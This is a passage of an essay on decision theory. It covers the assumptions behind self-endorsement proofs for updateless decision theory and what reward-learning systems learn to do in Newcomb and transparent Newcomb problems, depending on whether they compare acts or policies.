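The agent now trusts its later choices because it knows how it will make them, even though it doesn't know what they will be. Demski and colleagues consider this last assumption too strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations in ways that may not be computable.

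Even a theorem with more realistic assumptions wouldn't show that UDT is rational. If policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility, the same proof shows that an agent that ranks complete policies by expected utility and picks the worst also never strictly prefers to modify itself. An updateless agent whose prior gives too much weight to Lizard World would also keep its rule and its prior. Self-endorsement shows that a rule's evaluation of itself agrees with its evaluations of acts, but both could be wrong.

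### What learning systems come to do

A system that learns from rewards needn't start with any decision theory, but it may not be a more neutral test, because what it learns depends on how it learns. Suppose such a system plays Newcomb's problem many times. It estimates from recent rounds what each act earns, usually performs the act with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other.

If the predictor foresees each choice with 95 per cent accuracy, taking one box earns far more on average, and the system learns to do that. Now suppose the predictor always foresees the system's usual choice but can't foresee its experiments. If the system usually takes one box, it earns $1,000,000 each time but $1,001,000 when it experiments with taking both, so it can't settle on one box. It can settle on taking both, because it then earns $1,000 from its usual choice and nothing when it experiments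 with taking one.

In transparent Newcomb, a system that estimates the payoff of each act separately for each thing it might see will learn that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. If it instead tried complete policies for long periods and compared their total earnings, it would learn to leave the $1,000 behind when it saw the million. A designer who chooses between these methods in effect decides whether the system compares acts or policies. Neither result shows that the designer chose correctly, just as a lineage's success doesn't show that its members ought to want descendants.

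Records of what people or machines earn can still change what a rule recommends. If the records showed that the predictor was right only half the time, evidential agents would take both boxes too. If they showed that adopting a new rule raises later earnings, a causal agent would have reason to adopt it. But the causal and updateless theorists can agree on every figure in the table of 2,000 players. They disagree about whether someone who can see the million should compare herself with everyone who follows her rule or only with the others who can see it.
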